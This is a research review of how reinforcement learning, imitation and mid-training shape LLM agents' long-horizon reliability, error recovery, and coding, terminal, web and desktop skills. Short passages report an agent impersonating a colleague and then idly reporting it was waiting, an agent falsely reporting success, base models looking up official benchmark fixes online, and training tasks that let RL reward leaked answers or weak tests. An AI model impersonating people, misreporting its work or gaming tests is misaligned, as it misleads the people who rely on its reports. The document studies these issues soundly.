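Qwen3 models did not self-condition with thinking enabled, a mode they learned through RL. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One explanation is that RL made the models aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another is that the setup deletes each turn's reasoning before the next, so the model works out every turn from scratch. The same models did self-condition with thinking turned off, so RL training alone was evidently not enough.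 Prompting models to reason step by step or check their earlier answers did not remove the effect either. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped without any training, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

When Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.8%. On that assumption, a difference of less than 0.2 points produces an 18-fold difference in length, which supports the argument that long-horizon skill is only a lower error rate per step. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. But much of that gap comes from the use of written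 reasoning, so it doesn't measure what RL added.

Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than repairing software. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on one and 48% on another, but they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later tested the same Qwen3 models on simple tasks and found that inserting extra text harmed their running count far more than their processing of the current item, which again suggests that keeping track is the fragile part.

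In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) collect further evidence that real agents' errors come in clusters. With an early GPT-4 coding agent, attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard files probably explain some of that drop. A comparison of repeated runs that controlled for the model and the task is more convincing. After an agent made an unusual tool call, the chance that its next call was also unusual was 22.7 percentage points higher.

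An agent's mistakes also change its environment, which doesn't happen in the number task. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, erasing the record of the deletion from its history won't bring the file back and may remove the only clue that something is wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports this problem. So hiding old mistakes, which worked for the running total, is not a general remedy. An agent on a long task has to notice and repair its errors.

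### Adding recovery to the calculation

Let *e* be the error rate per step and *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs. Only unrepaired errors ruin the attempt, so the horizon becomes

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

If an agent makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none of them, its horizon is 34 steps. If it repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of steps do lasting damage and its horizon is about 173 steps, five times as long, though it makes errors just as often. A successful 173-step run would contain nearly three repaired errors on average.

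An agent that made errors on only 0.4% of steps and repaired none would have the same horizon. We therefore cannot tell from a success rate or a time horizon whether training made an agent more careful or better at recovering from errors. The difference does show when turns are limited, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, because repairs use up turns.

Real errors often go unnoticed for a while before they do serious harm. Wang and colleagues model this with a 3% chance per step that a healthy run picks up an error, and a 5% chance on each further step that the error becomes irreversible. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about 60% do. The numbers are only illustrative, but survival depends mostly on recovery in this model too.

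Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. This suggests that many of the errors were detectable, though a sample of only failures can't show how often agents recover.

One run from another collection shows how much damage a single lapse can do. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The error rate per step in this run is hard to determine because waiting is sensible after asking someone a question. One could count two errors, or more than 80 if each turn of waiting is also an error.

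### Which steps RL improved

Zhu and colleagues tested the deflationary argument more directly, by comparing the individual actions of Qwen3-4B before and after RL. They used the FrozenLake grid and DeepCoder-MT's programming tasks. They took equal numbers of situations from the middle of each model's runs and had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation. On FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they ran each proposed program and measured the share of tests it passed.

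They then did the same just after an error. On FrozenLake, they inserted a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. They also let both models continue from these errors to the end of the task.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model chose the better action, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
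| RL-trained model chose the better action, after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing from an error, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success when continuing from an error, RL-trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

If RL had made every step slightly more reliable, the RL-trained model should have been ahead in the first row. But its actions were on average no better than the starting model's, and perhaps slightly worse. It was behind early in a run and ahead later, when there had been more time for things to go wrong. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the score for whole runs rose by 0.33 while the score for single actions fell by 0.10 (both scores run from 0 to 1).

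The reward probably explains this. It depended only on whether the agent eventually succeeded, so a careless first draft was not penalized as long as the agent fixed it in time. The DeepCoder-MT measure may also slightly underrate the RL-trained model, because a program that fails informatively scores no better than one that fails uselessly. This is much less of a problem on FrozenLake, where the score takes the rest of the game into account.

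This pattern does not hold for all RL training. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, so that the agent sometimes had few turns to correct mistakes, its single actions improved as well. Training an agent on FrozenLake with GiGPO, an RL method that also gives credit to individual steps, improved its single actions too. On DeepCoder-MT, where the same situation rarely occurs twice, GiGPO assigned credit to individual steps less accurately and produced no consistent improvement.

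The inserted errors are also only stand-ins for real ones, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may notice a random bad move more easily than a mistake that follows from its own misunderstanding. So on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL, they used 191 failed calls that the two models had made themselves, about half from each. The RL-trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. This supports the main result, though a failed call usually produces an error message, and many real mistakes don't.

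### Ordinary actions, improbable runs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how unlikely the RL-trained model's actions on Terminal-Bench were under the starting model. They used the negative logarithm of the probability the starting model gave each action, so a higher number means a less likely action. The average was 10.25 for the starting model's own actions and 12.20 for the RL-trained model's. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the RL-trained model's single actions looked fairly typical of the starting model.

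For each complete run, Zhu and colleagues took the ratio of the probability that the RL-trained model gave each response, including its reasoning, to the probability that the starting model gave it, and summed the logarithms of these ratios. The total was about 228 for the RL-trained model's successful runs, which means their exact text was about 10^99 times likelier under the RL-trained model than under the starting model. For the starting model's successful runs, the total was only 26. The difference was still about 186 between runs of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

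Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL may have made the model better at combining plausible actions into long runs. This would explain how, without choosing better actions at each step, it can solve tasks that the starting model misses in 128 attempts. The numbers are compatible with that, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on the exact wording of a run, and many differently worded runs would solve the same task. If RL had made every token in a 20,000-token run 1% more likely, the total would be about 199. Some of the 228 could therefore come from a change in writing style.

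This pattern also follows from the deflationary argument. An average gap of 1.95 per action means a factor of about seven, and 20 actions that are each seven times less likely make the whole run about 10^17 times less likely, by the same multiplication as in p^n. The starting model's successful runs also give some support to the view that RL reweights existing behavior. Their total is positive, which means that the RL-trained model assigned those runs a higher probability than the starting model did, as one would expect if RL had reinforced the kinds of runs that already worked.

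### Whether recovery was already there

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports a different result from Zhu and colleagues. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B on BFCL and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and used GPT-5.6 Terra to mark every error and whether the agent later corrected it. The starting model made errors on 19.5% of its steps and recovered from 18.7% of those errors. Ordinary RL reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged, as the deflationary argument predicts.

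The two results may be less contradictory than they appear. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same errors, while Li and Cai counted the errors each model made on its own, and RL changes which errors a model makes. Suppose the starting model makes ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and repairs 30% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. RL then prevents eight of the easy errors and raises the repair rates to 45% and 15%. The model is now 1.5 times as likely to repair each kind of error, but its overall recovery rate is still 20% because most of its remaining errors are hard. The matched comparison is therefore a better test of recovery, though Li and Cai's better reflects what happens in an ordinary run. The studies also used different RL algorithms and training tasks, so some of the disagreement may be real.

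Li and Cai raised the recovery rate by training for it directly. When a run went wrong or started to repeat itself, a stronger model wrote a hint, and the agent tried again from that point. They removed the hints before updating the model, so it had to learn to recover without them. The recovery rate was 2.5 points higher than with ordinary RL, and the overall score was 45.4% instead of 41.3%. The stronger model's hints make it difficult to credit the gain to RL alone.

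Some evidence suggests that models can also recover better without further training. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) changed only how a tool's error message reaches the model, such as its place in the conversation and the guidance that comes with it. On one benchmark, this raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second, smaller set of tasks that included silent errors. Some of the ability to recover is evidently present but unused, just as a base model proved able to fix bugs when given a better format. This ability doesn't necessarily come from pretraining, because models that use tools have usually had other training too.

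An agent's earlier actions in the same run also seem to matter. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the earlier one. The agent then recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Errors that recur might just be easier to fix. But if the effect is real, it is the useful counterpart of self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes, because the model can learn from an earlier repair how to make the next one.

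The argument that RL only makes each step a little more reliable therefore fails for the small models that Zhu and colleagues trained. The results are still consistent with a narrower version, in which RL strengthens an ability to recover from errors that the model learned in pretraining, perhaps from forum threads. The starting model could already recover from some of the inserted errors, and RL made it do so more often. The case for new skills predicted that an RL-trained agent would make a kind of repair that its starting model practically never makes, and these experiments don't show that.

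Averages over 16 proposed actions can't settle this, because a model that rarely repairs an error would look much like one that never does. A better test would sample the starting model several hundred times from each error that the RL-trained agent overcame. If the samples nearly always included a suitable repair, RL would mainly have made an existing ability more reliable. If the samples never included one for whole classes of errors, that would be good evidence of a new skill. The test would also need much larger models, since the step-by-step comparison covers only one model with 4 billion parameters.

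## Where coding, terminal and web-research skills enter training

The model that Zhu and colleagues compared before and after RL had already gone through several stages of training, and it could have learned to recover from errors in any of them. Testing a model after each stage shows where its scores rise, but developers rarely publish these results for a whole run. Partial results exist for software repair, terminal work and web research. In software repair, imitating a strong agent usually adds more than RL does, and newer base models have much of the skill before post-training. The best evidence that RL can build a skill from almost nothing comes from simulated environments, where small models had no demonstrations and rarely succeeded before RL.

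### Repairing software with RL alone

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, trained Qwen3-32B as a coding agent using RL without demonstrations. The 4,500 training tasks were repairs from real code repositories, excluding those that SWE-bench Verified draws on. The agent had a shell, a search tool and a file editor. The reward was 1 if the final code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 steps of a GRPO variant, which took six days on 64 GPUs, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

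Alibaba had already put Qwen3-32B through SFT and RL before this agentic RL run, although the announcement describes the run as training from scratch. Agentic RL therefore added the 19 points to a model that could already reason at length and call tools.

The agent also began to test edge cases and look for the project's existing tests before submitting. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning to locate a bug, but only 100 to 200 for routine steps such as running a script. The developers report these behaviors as anecdotes, without counts from before and after training, so the starting model may sometimes have done the same.

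RL on two different collections of repair tasks brought little improvement, often because every attempt in a group failed. The developers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude models, which took it to just under 40%, roughly the score it reached with RL alone. Running 100 steps of RL after that added nothing. One possible cause is that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL, which Singhal and colleagues report in both their own work and other groups'.

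### Imitation and mid-training

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) measures what mid-training adds to SFT, using true base models from the Qwen2.5 family. To collect demonstrations, the researchers ran GLM-4.6, a finished model from Zhipu, up to four times on each of many repair tasks. This produced 74,000 trajectories, and they used the 18,500 that passed all the tests for SFT. SFT has no reward, but the test results determined which trajectories the model was trained to imitate.

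The mid-training data consisted of 69 billion tokens of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The researchers arranged each one in the order an agent works: the issue, the relevant files, then the edits. One version added the GLM-4.6 trajectories, including the failures. For comparison, the researchers used SWE-smith, a smaller public set of demonstrations, most of which came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives success on SWE-bench Verified.

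| Training of the base model | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on SWE-smith | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Pull requests, then SFT on SWE-smith | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| SFT on GLM-4.6's successes | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Pull requests, then SFT on GLM-4.6's successes | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and trajectories, then SFT on GLM-4.6's successes | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Better demonstrations added about 18 points, although the better set was also six times larger. Mid-training added 5 to 8 points when followed by the weaker SFT, but at most 3 with the stronger one. Kimi-Dev, a rival model built on the same 72-billion-parameter base, had gone through about 150 billion tokens of mid-training and a round of RL on a fixed repair workflow. After SFT on GLM-4.6's successful attempts, it scored 56.2%, no better than the base model after the same SFT.

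Mid-training can also produce a working agent without any SFT. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1% of the tasks after mid-training on trajectories alone, and 54.8% when the data also included pull requests in Python. Without trajectories in the data, the models could not work as agents until after SFT. This fits the intermediate view quite well, since pull requests seem to supply knowledge of how code changes, while trajectories teach the model to act, read the result and act again. But here the model learned to combine the two by imitation, not through RL.

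Imitation also seems to beat RL from similar starting points. The comparison table in *daVinci-Dev* lists two agents built from Qwen3-32B with SFT alone at 52.6% and 54.6%, and Together AI's RL agent at 42.2%. Golubev and colleagues took the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 39% with rejection fine-tuning and RL, while training the base version to imitate GLM-4.6 took it to 56.6%. These agents ran in different scaffolds, though, which can affect scores just as much. A model that Singhal and colleagues trained scored 59.7% in one scaffold and 42.1% in another.

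RL seems to add less after strong SFT, as the small gain in *SWE-Master* suggested. Singhal and colleagues also found it difficult to get clear gains from RL when starting from a strong SFT checkpoint of their smaller model, but they report only a 20-step run, which is too short to measure what RL could add.

### Agent skill before post-training

Qin and colleagues usually gave the base models they tested on software repair three opening steps from another model's run. Without those steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still solved 24% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, down from 33%, and MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%, down from 42%. Beyond code repair, six base models solved between 12.5% and 26.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and answered between 14.6% and 29.4% of the difficult research questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

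Newer base models did much better on software repair than older ones. Qwen3-30B solved 7.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3.5-9B, from the following generation and less than a third of the size, solved 21.9%. Qin and colleagues then gave four base models the same light SFT on 70,000 examples:

| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 18.7% |
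| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 37.5% |

The two weaker models gained about 12 points, but the two newer Qwen models gained only about 3. The newer Qwen models had probably already learned from agent trajectories before Alibaba released them as "base" models, so light SFT had less to add. Better training data in general could also explain the smaller gains.

The researchers could test this explanation more directly on their own 30-billion-parameter model, because they knew what it had been trained on. The first stage was general pretraining. The second added question-and-answer and instruction-following data, but no agent trajectories. After it, the share of turns that the scaffold could parse rose from 89% to 99%, and the share of valid tool calls from 80% to 97%, yet the model resolved only 10% of the issues. The third stage introduced trajectories, and the model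 then resolved 27%. It also edited code and ran tests far more often. Two further stages raised the share of issues resolved only to 31%.

Before any RL, this model learned to write well-formed tool calls mostly from ordinary training data, and it gained much of its ability to carry out repairs when the trajectories were added. However, the third stage also lengthened the training sequences from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and a model trained on short sequences may fail a repair simply because it handles long records poorly.

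Singhal and colleagues largely avoided that problem. They mid-trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens each, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Only one version's data included agent trajectories. They then applied the same SFT to both versions and the original model.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified, usual scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, average of six scaffolds |
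|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| Without trajectories | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| With trajectories | 63.5% | 59.8% |

Trajectories added 3 points in the usual scaffold, not much more than the variation between runs, but an average of 10 points across six scaffolds. SFT had left the model with skills that depended heavily on the scaffold, and seeing trajectories from many scaffolds apparently reduced that dependence. Compared with the model without mid-training, scores rose by 14 points in Pi and 7 in Hermes, even though a published breakdown of the trajectories names neither scaffold. These figures probably understate how much a model can learn from trajectories, because the SFT that followed mid-training used another 430,000 trajectories.

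Ord's argument about information left out what an agent reads while working, such as the output of its tools. When Singhal and colleagues also trained a model to predict that output in mid-training, success after SFT fell from 37.8% to 27.5%, although in principle the model might have learned more. They suggest that file dumps and test logs are so long and noisy that predicting them takes capacity away from learning to act.

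### Terminal work

On Terminal-Bench, SFT and RL have produced almost the same gain from the same starting model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that SFT on about 15,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-8B from 2.5% to 11.8%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal, trained from the same model on 490,500 trajectories, reached 13.0%.

In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in 4,567 terminal environments. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn data-science notebooks, lists of commands and questions from forums such as Stack Overflow into tasks with tests. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing all of them. GRPO can learn from a task only when different attempts earn different rewards. That happened on only 49% of tasks with a pass/fail reward, but on 86% with partial credit. The best run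 raised the model's score from 3.6% to 12%. Many of the forum pages were probably in Qwen3-8B's pretraining data, but that was evidently not enough to make it a competent terminal agent.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied RL without further SFT to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which was already post-trained. They used one recipe on 13 task collections, including the SETA environments and 13,565 tasks of their own. The table collects the terminal results. The Qwen3.5-9B rows use version 2.1 of the benchmark, which corrects some tasks, and the other rows use version 2.0.

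| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on 15,300 trajectories | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on 490,500 trajectories | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL on SETA tasks | 3.6% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RL on SETA tasks | 20.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RL on Tmax tasks | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RL on SETA tasks | 40% | 43% |

RL on the SETA tasks added about 8, 6 and 3 points to the scores of three models that had been up to 36 points apart. Qwen3.5-9B scored higher before this training than Qwen3-8B did after it. Differences in scaffold and RL method make the comparison rough, but they are unlikely to reverse it. At this scale of RL, the choice of starting model affects the score more than the RL does. This is some evidence that pretraining sets the limit, provided that "pretraining" includes all the earlier training Alibaba and DeepSeek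 gave these models.

Of the 13 task collections, 12 improved Qwen3.5-9B on average, most by 4 to 9 points. SWE-Smith, which consists of repository repair tasks, raised the model's terminal score to 27.3%, within the margin of error of the best result. Endless Terminals worked about as well, even though Gemini 3 Flash could solve 92% of a sample of its tasks. If such different tasks help about equally, RL probably teaches general habits of working in a terminal rather than knowledge of particular commands.

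TerminalTraj was the exception, as RL on its tasks lowered the average from 20.5% to 15.9%. Yet *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), which introduced the collection, reports that SFT on its trajectories added more than 10 points to Qwen2.5-Coder models that started between 0 and 5%. A collection that works well for imitation can evidently still be poor for RL.

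Shen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on coding benchmarks outside its training. Its score rose from 15% to 24% on CRUST-Bench and from 6.7% to 40% on CompileBench, though the second gain was only from one task to six out of 15. Some of what the model learned through RL therefore carried over to related tasks.

### Web research and simulated worlds

For web research, most stage-by-stage evidence concerns training before RL. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compares a Qwen3 base model with a version that was further pretrained on agent data. With the same post-training, the further-pretrained version scored higher in every configuration on four research benchmarks, including BrowseComp, whose questions have answers that are hard to find online. The scores also varied significantly with the post-training data. Singhal and colleagues designed their mid-training for coding,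 but it also raised their larger model's BrowseComp score from 61.8% to 64.8% when both versions received the same SFT.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) tests what RL can do without demonstrations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in five environments: a search engine for factual questions, working copies of websites (WebArena), a crafting game (TextCraft), a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). The last column shows a second version, in which they raised the limit on turns in stages during training.

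| Environment | Starting model | After RL | After RL with staged turn limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| TextCraft | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

An earlier project, Search-R1, used RL to teach Qwen2.5 models to search, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on the same search questions. The gains were largest in the simulated worlds, where rules are fixed and feedback is clear, and smaller on search questions and websites, the tasks closest to real web research.

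On SciWorld, RL mainly made the model reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. The starting model almost always failed, but with 64 attempts per task, the RL-trained model led by only about 7 points. The gap can be this small because even a model with a 1.5% chance on every task would solve 62% of them within 64 attempts.

The starting model's size also made a large difference. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 began at 1.0% on SciWorld, almost level with the 7-billion version, but the same kind of RL raised it only to 22.5%. On tasks that involve finding an object, both models began at 0%, and RL raised the larger one to 66% but left the smaller one at 0%. The larger model had some advantage that single-attempt success rates before RL did not reveal. This supports the claim that earlier training determines resources that RL depends on.

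A poor RL algorithm's failure can look like a limit of this kind. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on search questions with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, it scored 13.3%, no better than the 13.5% it started with. With GRPO, the same model reached 25.8%.

### How training without demonstrations collapses

In multi-turn RL, an agent often improves at first and then gets much worse. In the search environment of *AgentGym-RL*, agents limited to 10 turns improved faster early on than agents limited to 5, but their performance soon collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but performance stopped improving. An agent that has not yet learned to search well wastes most of its extra turns, and the single reward at the end doesn't show which turns were useful. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages avoided both the collapse and the plateau.

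*RAGEN* (2025) examines such collapses in small Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models. In a simple gambling task and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, scores rose early and then fell. The models began with varied reasoning but ended up repeating a few fixed phrases. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap." Because the model trains on its own output, a phrase that happens to appear in successful runs becomes more common, and the model then trains on it even more. Over 200 training steps on Sokoban, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90.

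Warning signs appeared before the scores fell. In one run on FrozenLake, rewards within each group of attempts became nearly identical at around step 40, but the average reward did not fall until about step 90. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards helped, and on FrozenLake, discarding half of the tasks this way prevented the collapse. Training on a simulated shopping task, where the model did well from the start, did not collapse even without this filtering.

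Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a form of collapse that is harder to notice, in which the model continues to write varied reasoning that no longer depends on the task. They detect it by checking which of, say, 64 tasks makes a piece of reasoning most probable under the model. This identifies the original task when the reasoning depends on it, but only 1 time in 64 when the reasoning is fully generic. A related measure of this dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the usual measures of variety had a slightly negative correlation.

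Their explanation is that training combines the reward with penalties that apply equally to every task, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the reward has almost no effect on training, and the penalties make the reasoning for every task drift toward the same generic text. Training on the tasks with the most varied rewards again improved both the reasoning and the scores.

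In long software runs, an agent can also stumble on a correct patch and then edit files at random until it runs out of turns. Rewarding that run would reinforce the random edits. Together AI therefore excluded every run that reached a limit on length, turns or time, even when its code passed the tests. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed a collapse during training.

RL without demonstrations broke down on tasks that the starting models did badly, but staged limits and better task selection prevented many of these collapses without any change to pretraining. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on what a starting model could learn.

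### Borrowed skills and leaked answers

The large gains from SFT partly reflect RL that was done on other models. The demonstrations in *daVinci-Dev* came from GLM-4.6, which had itself been trained with RL, and most of the SFT trajectories that Singhal and colleagues used came from its successor, GLM-5.2. When a model improves by 18 points by imitating a better agent, this shows that imitation can pass on the skill, but not that the skill could have arisen without RL. A developer with no stronger agent to imitate may depend on RL much more.

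RL runs can also benefit from stronger models, though less directly. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Tmax tasks. Tasks aren't demonstrations, but they need to be at a useful level of difficulty, and a stronger model may be better at choosing them. Ivison and colleagues report that tasks written by the model being trained still produced strong improvements, so a stronger task writer helps but isn't essential.

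The same borrowing now affects base models that developers mid-train on agent trajectories. The NVIDIA data contains more than a million such trajectories. A clean test of what RL can add to pretraining on ordinary text would apply only RL to a model trained solely on text from before such agents existed. None of these runs does that. *AgentGym-RL* probably comes closest because it starts from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, but those models were instruction-tuned.

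Leaked solutions are another problem, because the fixes for the issues in SWE-bench Verified are public and a model may have seen them in pretraining. *daVinci-Dev* and Singhal and colleagues both removed the benchmark's repositories from their own data, but they could not remove what their base models had already learned. An agent may also look up the fix during a test. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs by base models and found only 17 that appeared to look online for the official fix, so lookups can't explain much of their results, though the models could still have remembered fixes from pretraining.

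Memorized fixes could also mislead us about what each training stage taught. If a base model remembers a fix but never gets as far as editing the file, training that teaches it to edit and submit will seem to have taught it to repair the bug. Tasks written from scratch are a partial check. On the DeepSWE benchmark, whose tasks have no public solution to remember, mid-training raised the larger NVIDIA model's score from 11.7% to 15.7% when followed by the same SFT, a bigger gain than on SWE-bench Verified. So mid-training must have done more than help the model submit fixes it remembered.

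Training tasks leak answers as well. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to check their task collection before repairing it. The model flagged 10.9% of the tasks for giving away the answer in their starting files, and 76.4% for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. RL on such tasks can reward an agent for finding the answer or passing a weak test. When that happens, a higher training reward is not evidence of greater skill.

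Even with clean data, how much of a skill is credited to each training stage depends on the order of the stages. Qwen3-8B reached about 12% on Terminal-Bench with either SFT or RL alone. If developers ran one after the other, the second would probably add much less than it does by itself, because the model would already have learned some of what it teaches. Most open recipes run SFT first, so the few points that RL adds afterwards are likely to understate what it could have taught the same model on its own.

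## How computer-use agents learned to operate a desktop

Coding and web research mostly involve text, which is abundant in pretraining data. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at a given pixel or the shortcut Ctrl+S. Pretraining data contains few records of such work, so desktop control seems a good place to look for a skill that RL taught from scratch. Agents that see only screenshots have raised their scores from about 6% to nearly 90% in under three years. But where developers report scores by training stage, imitation usually accounts for more of the improvement than RL does.

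### One task, step by step

The agent has to recognize text, icons and the active window on the screen. It has to find the exact position of the control it needs, a step researchers call grounding. It also has to plan the order of its actions and detect when one did not have the intended effect.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a task in the email program Thunderbird. The user wants the program switched to Tags view, the Get Messages button hidden, and the program then closed so that it saves the settings. In two of the recorded attempts, the agent reached Tags view with the same five actions. In the first, it then switched off the whole header that contains the button. In the second, it opened the header's menu and unchecked "Show Get Messages", which left the other controls in place. Both times, the agent closed Thunderbird and reported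 success. A script then checked the saved settings and scored the first attempt 0 and the second 1.

In the failed attempt, the agent clicked the control it was aiming for, and the button did disappear. The plan was wrong, and the agent could have seen this in the next screenshot, because the other controls had disappeared too.

Five of the eight attempts at this task passed. Under GRPO, the updates to actions shared by all eight attempts cancel out, so training mainly changes the choices that separate passes from failures, such as whether to use the header or its menu.

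In another task, the agent did recover from a failed action. It had to find a shop's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022 and tried to select "Quarter" from a menu, but the action timed out. The agent then opened the menu, saw that the only options were Day, Month and Year, chose Month, and entered January 1 and March 31 as the dates.

### OSWorld and what its scores mean

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard test, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. The tasks use programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP, and 101 of them involve more than one program. When the agent stops, a script checks the resulting file or setting, so any route to the right result counts. Thirty tasks are impossible, and the agent passes these by recognizing that they can't be done.

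Computer science students who were new to the software completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.2% using only a text list of the elements on the screen, with their names and coordinates. The best model working from screenshots alone, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, completed 5.8%.

A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, came out on July 28, 2025, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page. Scores on the two versions are hard to compare. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 4 Sonnet higher on the corrected version (43.9%, versus 30.7% on the original) but an OpenAI agent lower (31.3%, versus 38.1%).

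Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on OSWorld-Verified in 2025, according to *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on August 1, 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. The top entry that month was an agent system that scored 90.2%. In November 2026, NorthCUA-Pro, a 397-billion-parameter model, scored 88.6%.

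These scores are weaker evidence of skill with a screen than they seem. Epoch AI reviewed every task and estimates that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, a model asked to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet can write a script that edits the file. Lai and colleagues tested a similar shortcut and found that, with no extra training, GPT-4o completed 11.2% of OSWorld tasks with the mouse and keyboard and 26.2% when it could also call ready-made functions for each program.

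Many instructions are also ambiguous. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether that task was fair. They found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, so a score near 90% leaves little room for improvement. Another 10% or so depend on live websites, which can change. Most tasks are short, with a median of six actions, and only about 12% need more than 20.

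XLANG Lab released a harder successor in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Scripts check many intermediate requirements, so an agent can earn partial credit. In the NorthCUA developers' comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, completing 41.7% of the tasks in full and earning 77.9% of the available credit. NorthCUA-Pro completed 30.6% in full. NorthCUA-Pro also struggles to carry information between websites. In a separate web benchmark, it completed 76% of the tasks on a single site but only 17 of the 48 that involved several.

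### Finding the right place to click

Xie and colleagues named grounding as one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 models. Supervised training has since removed much of this weakness. Each training example pairs a screenshot and an instruction with the position of the correct control. Many programs already describe their buttons and menus in a form that screen readers can use, so developers can produce examples in bulk. Wang and colleagues extracted 189,000 labelled elements this way and combined them with existing datasets.

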